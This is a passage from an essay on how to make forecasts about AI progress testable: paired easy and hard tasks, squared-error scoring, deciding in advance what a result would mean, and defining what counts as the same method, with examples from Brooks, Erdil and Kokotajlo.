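The forecast also needs a human baseline. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave about an 80% chance that by the end of that year AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon, or at a similarly hard game, without special training for it. For each of five areas, the post pairs an easier task like this one with a harder task at about 20%. The pair is more informative than a single prediction because it gives a range within which the forecaster expects progress to stop. For self-driving cars, Brooks's key measure is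 how often people have to intervene. A comparison with human drivers would also include accident rates.

A prediction with a date and a probability can be scored. If someone gives 70% and the event happens, the squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the squared error is 0.49. Always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, so a forecaster with real insight should average less than that. One forecast can't establish this, and ten are weak evidence, because someone guessing by coin flip will get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time.

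Near-term predictions help test disagreements about the more distant future. In a November 2026 conversation, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave more than 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) also reports their predictions for 2027, which anyone will be able to check by the start of 2028. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

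The forecaster also has to say in advance what the result would mean. Vitor had called drawing accurate pictures AI-complete, meaning that it required general intelligence. When GPT-4o drew them, people could conclude either that it had general intelligence or that the task had never required it, and nearly everyone concluded that the task had never required it. A sceptic who names the rope task should say how far their probability of a dead end would fall if a model passed. If it would not fall at all, then models' failure at the task was never a reason to believe in a dead end.

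Finally, forecasters have to define what counts as the same method. For a claim about deep learning, a system could reasonably count if many-layered networks trained by gradients perform most of the task and the system would fail the test without them. A forecast about language models should use a narrower definition that excludes networks that learn only from video. Forecasters should also decide beforehand whether a network that writes and runs its own image-analysis program qualifies.

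In 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In his scorecard for 2024, he counted this as a success and named transformers and large language models, even though these are deep networks trained by backpropagation.
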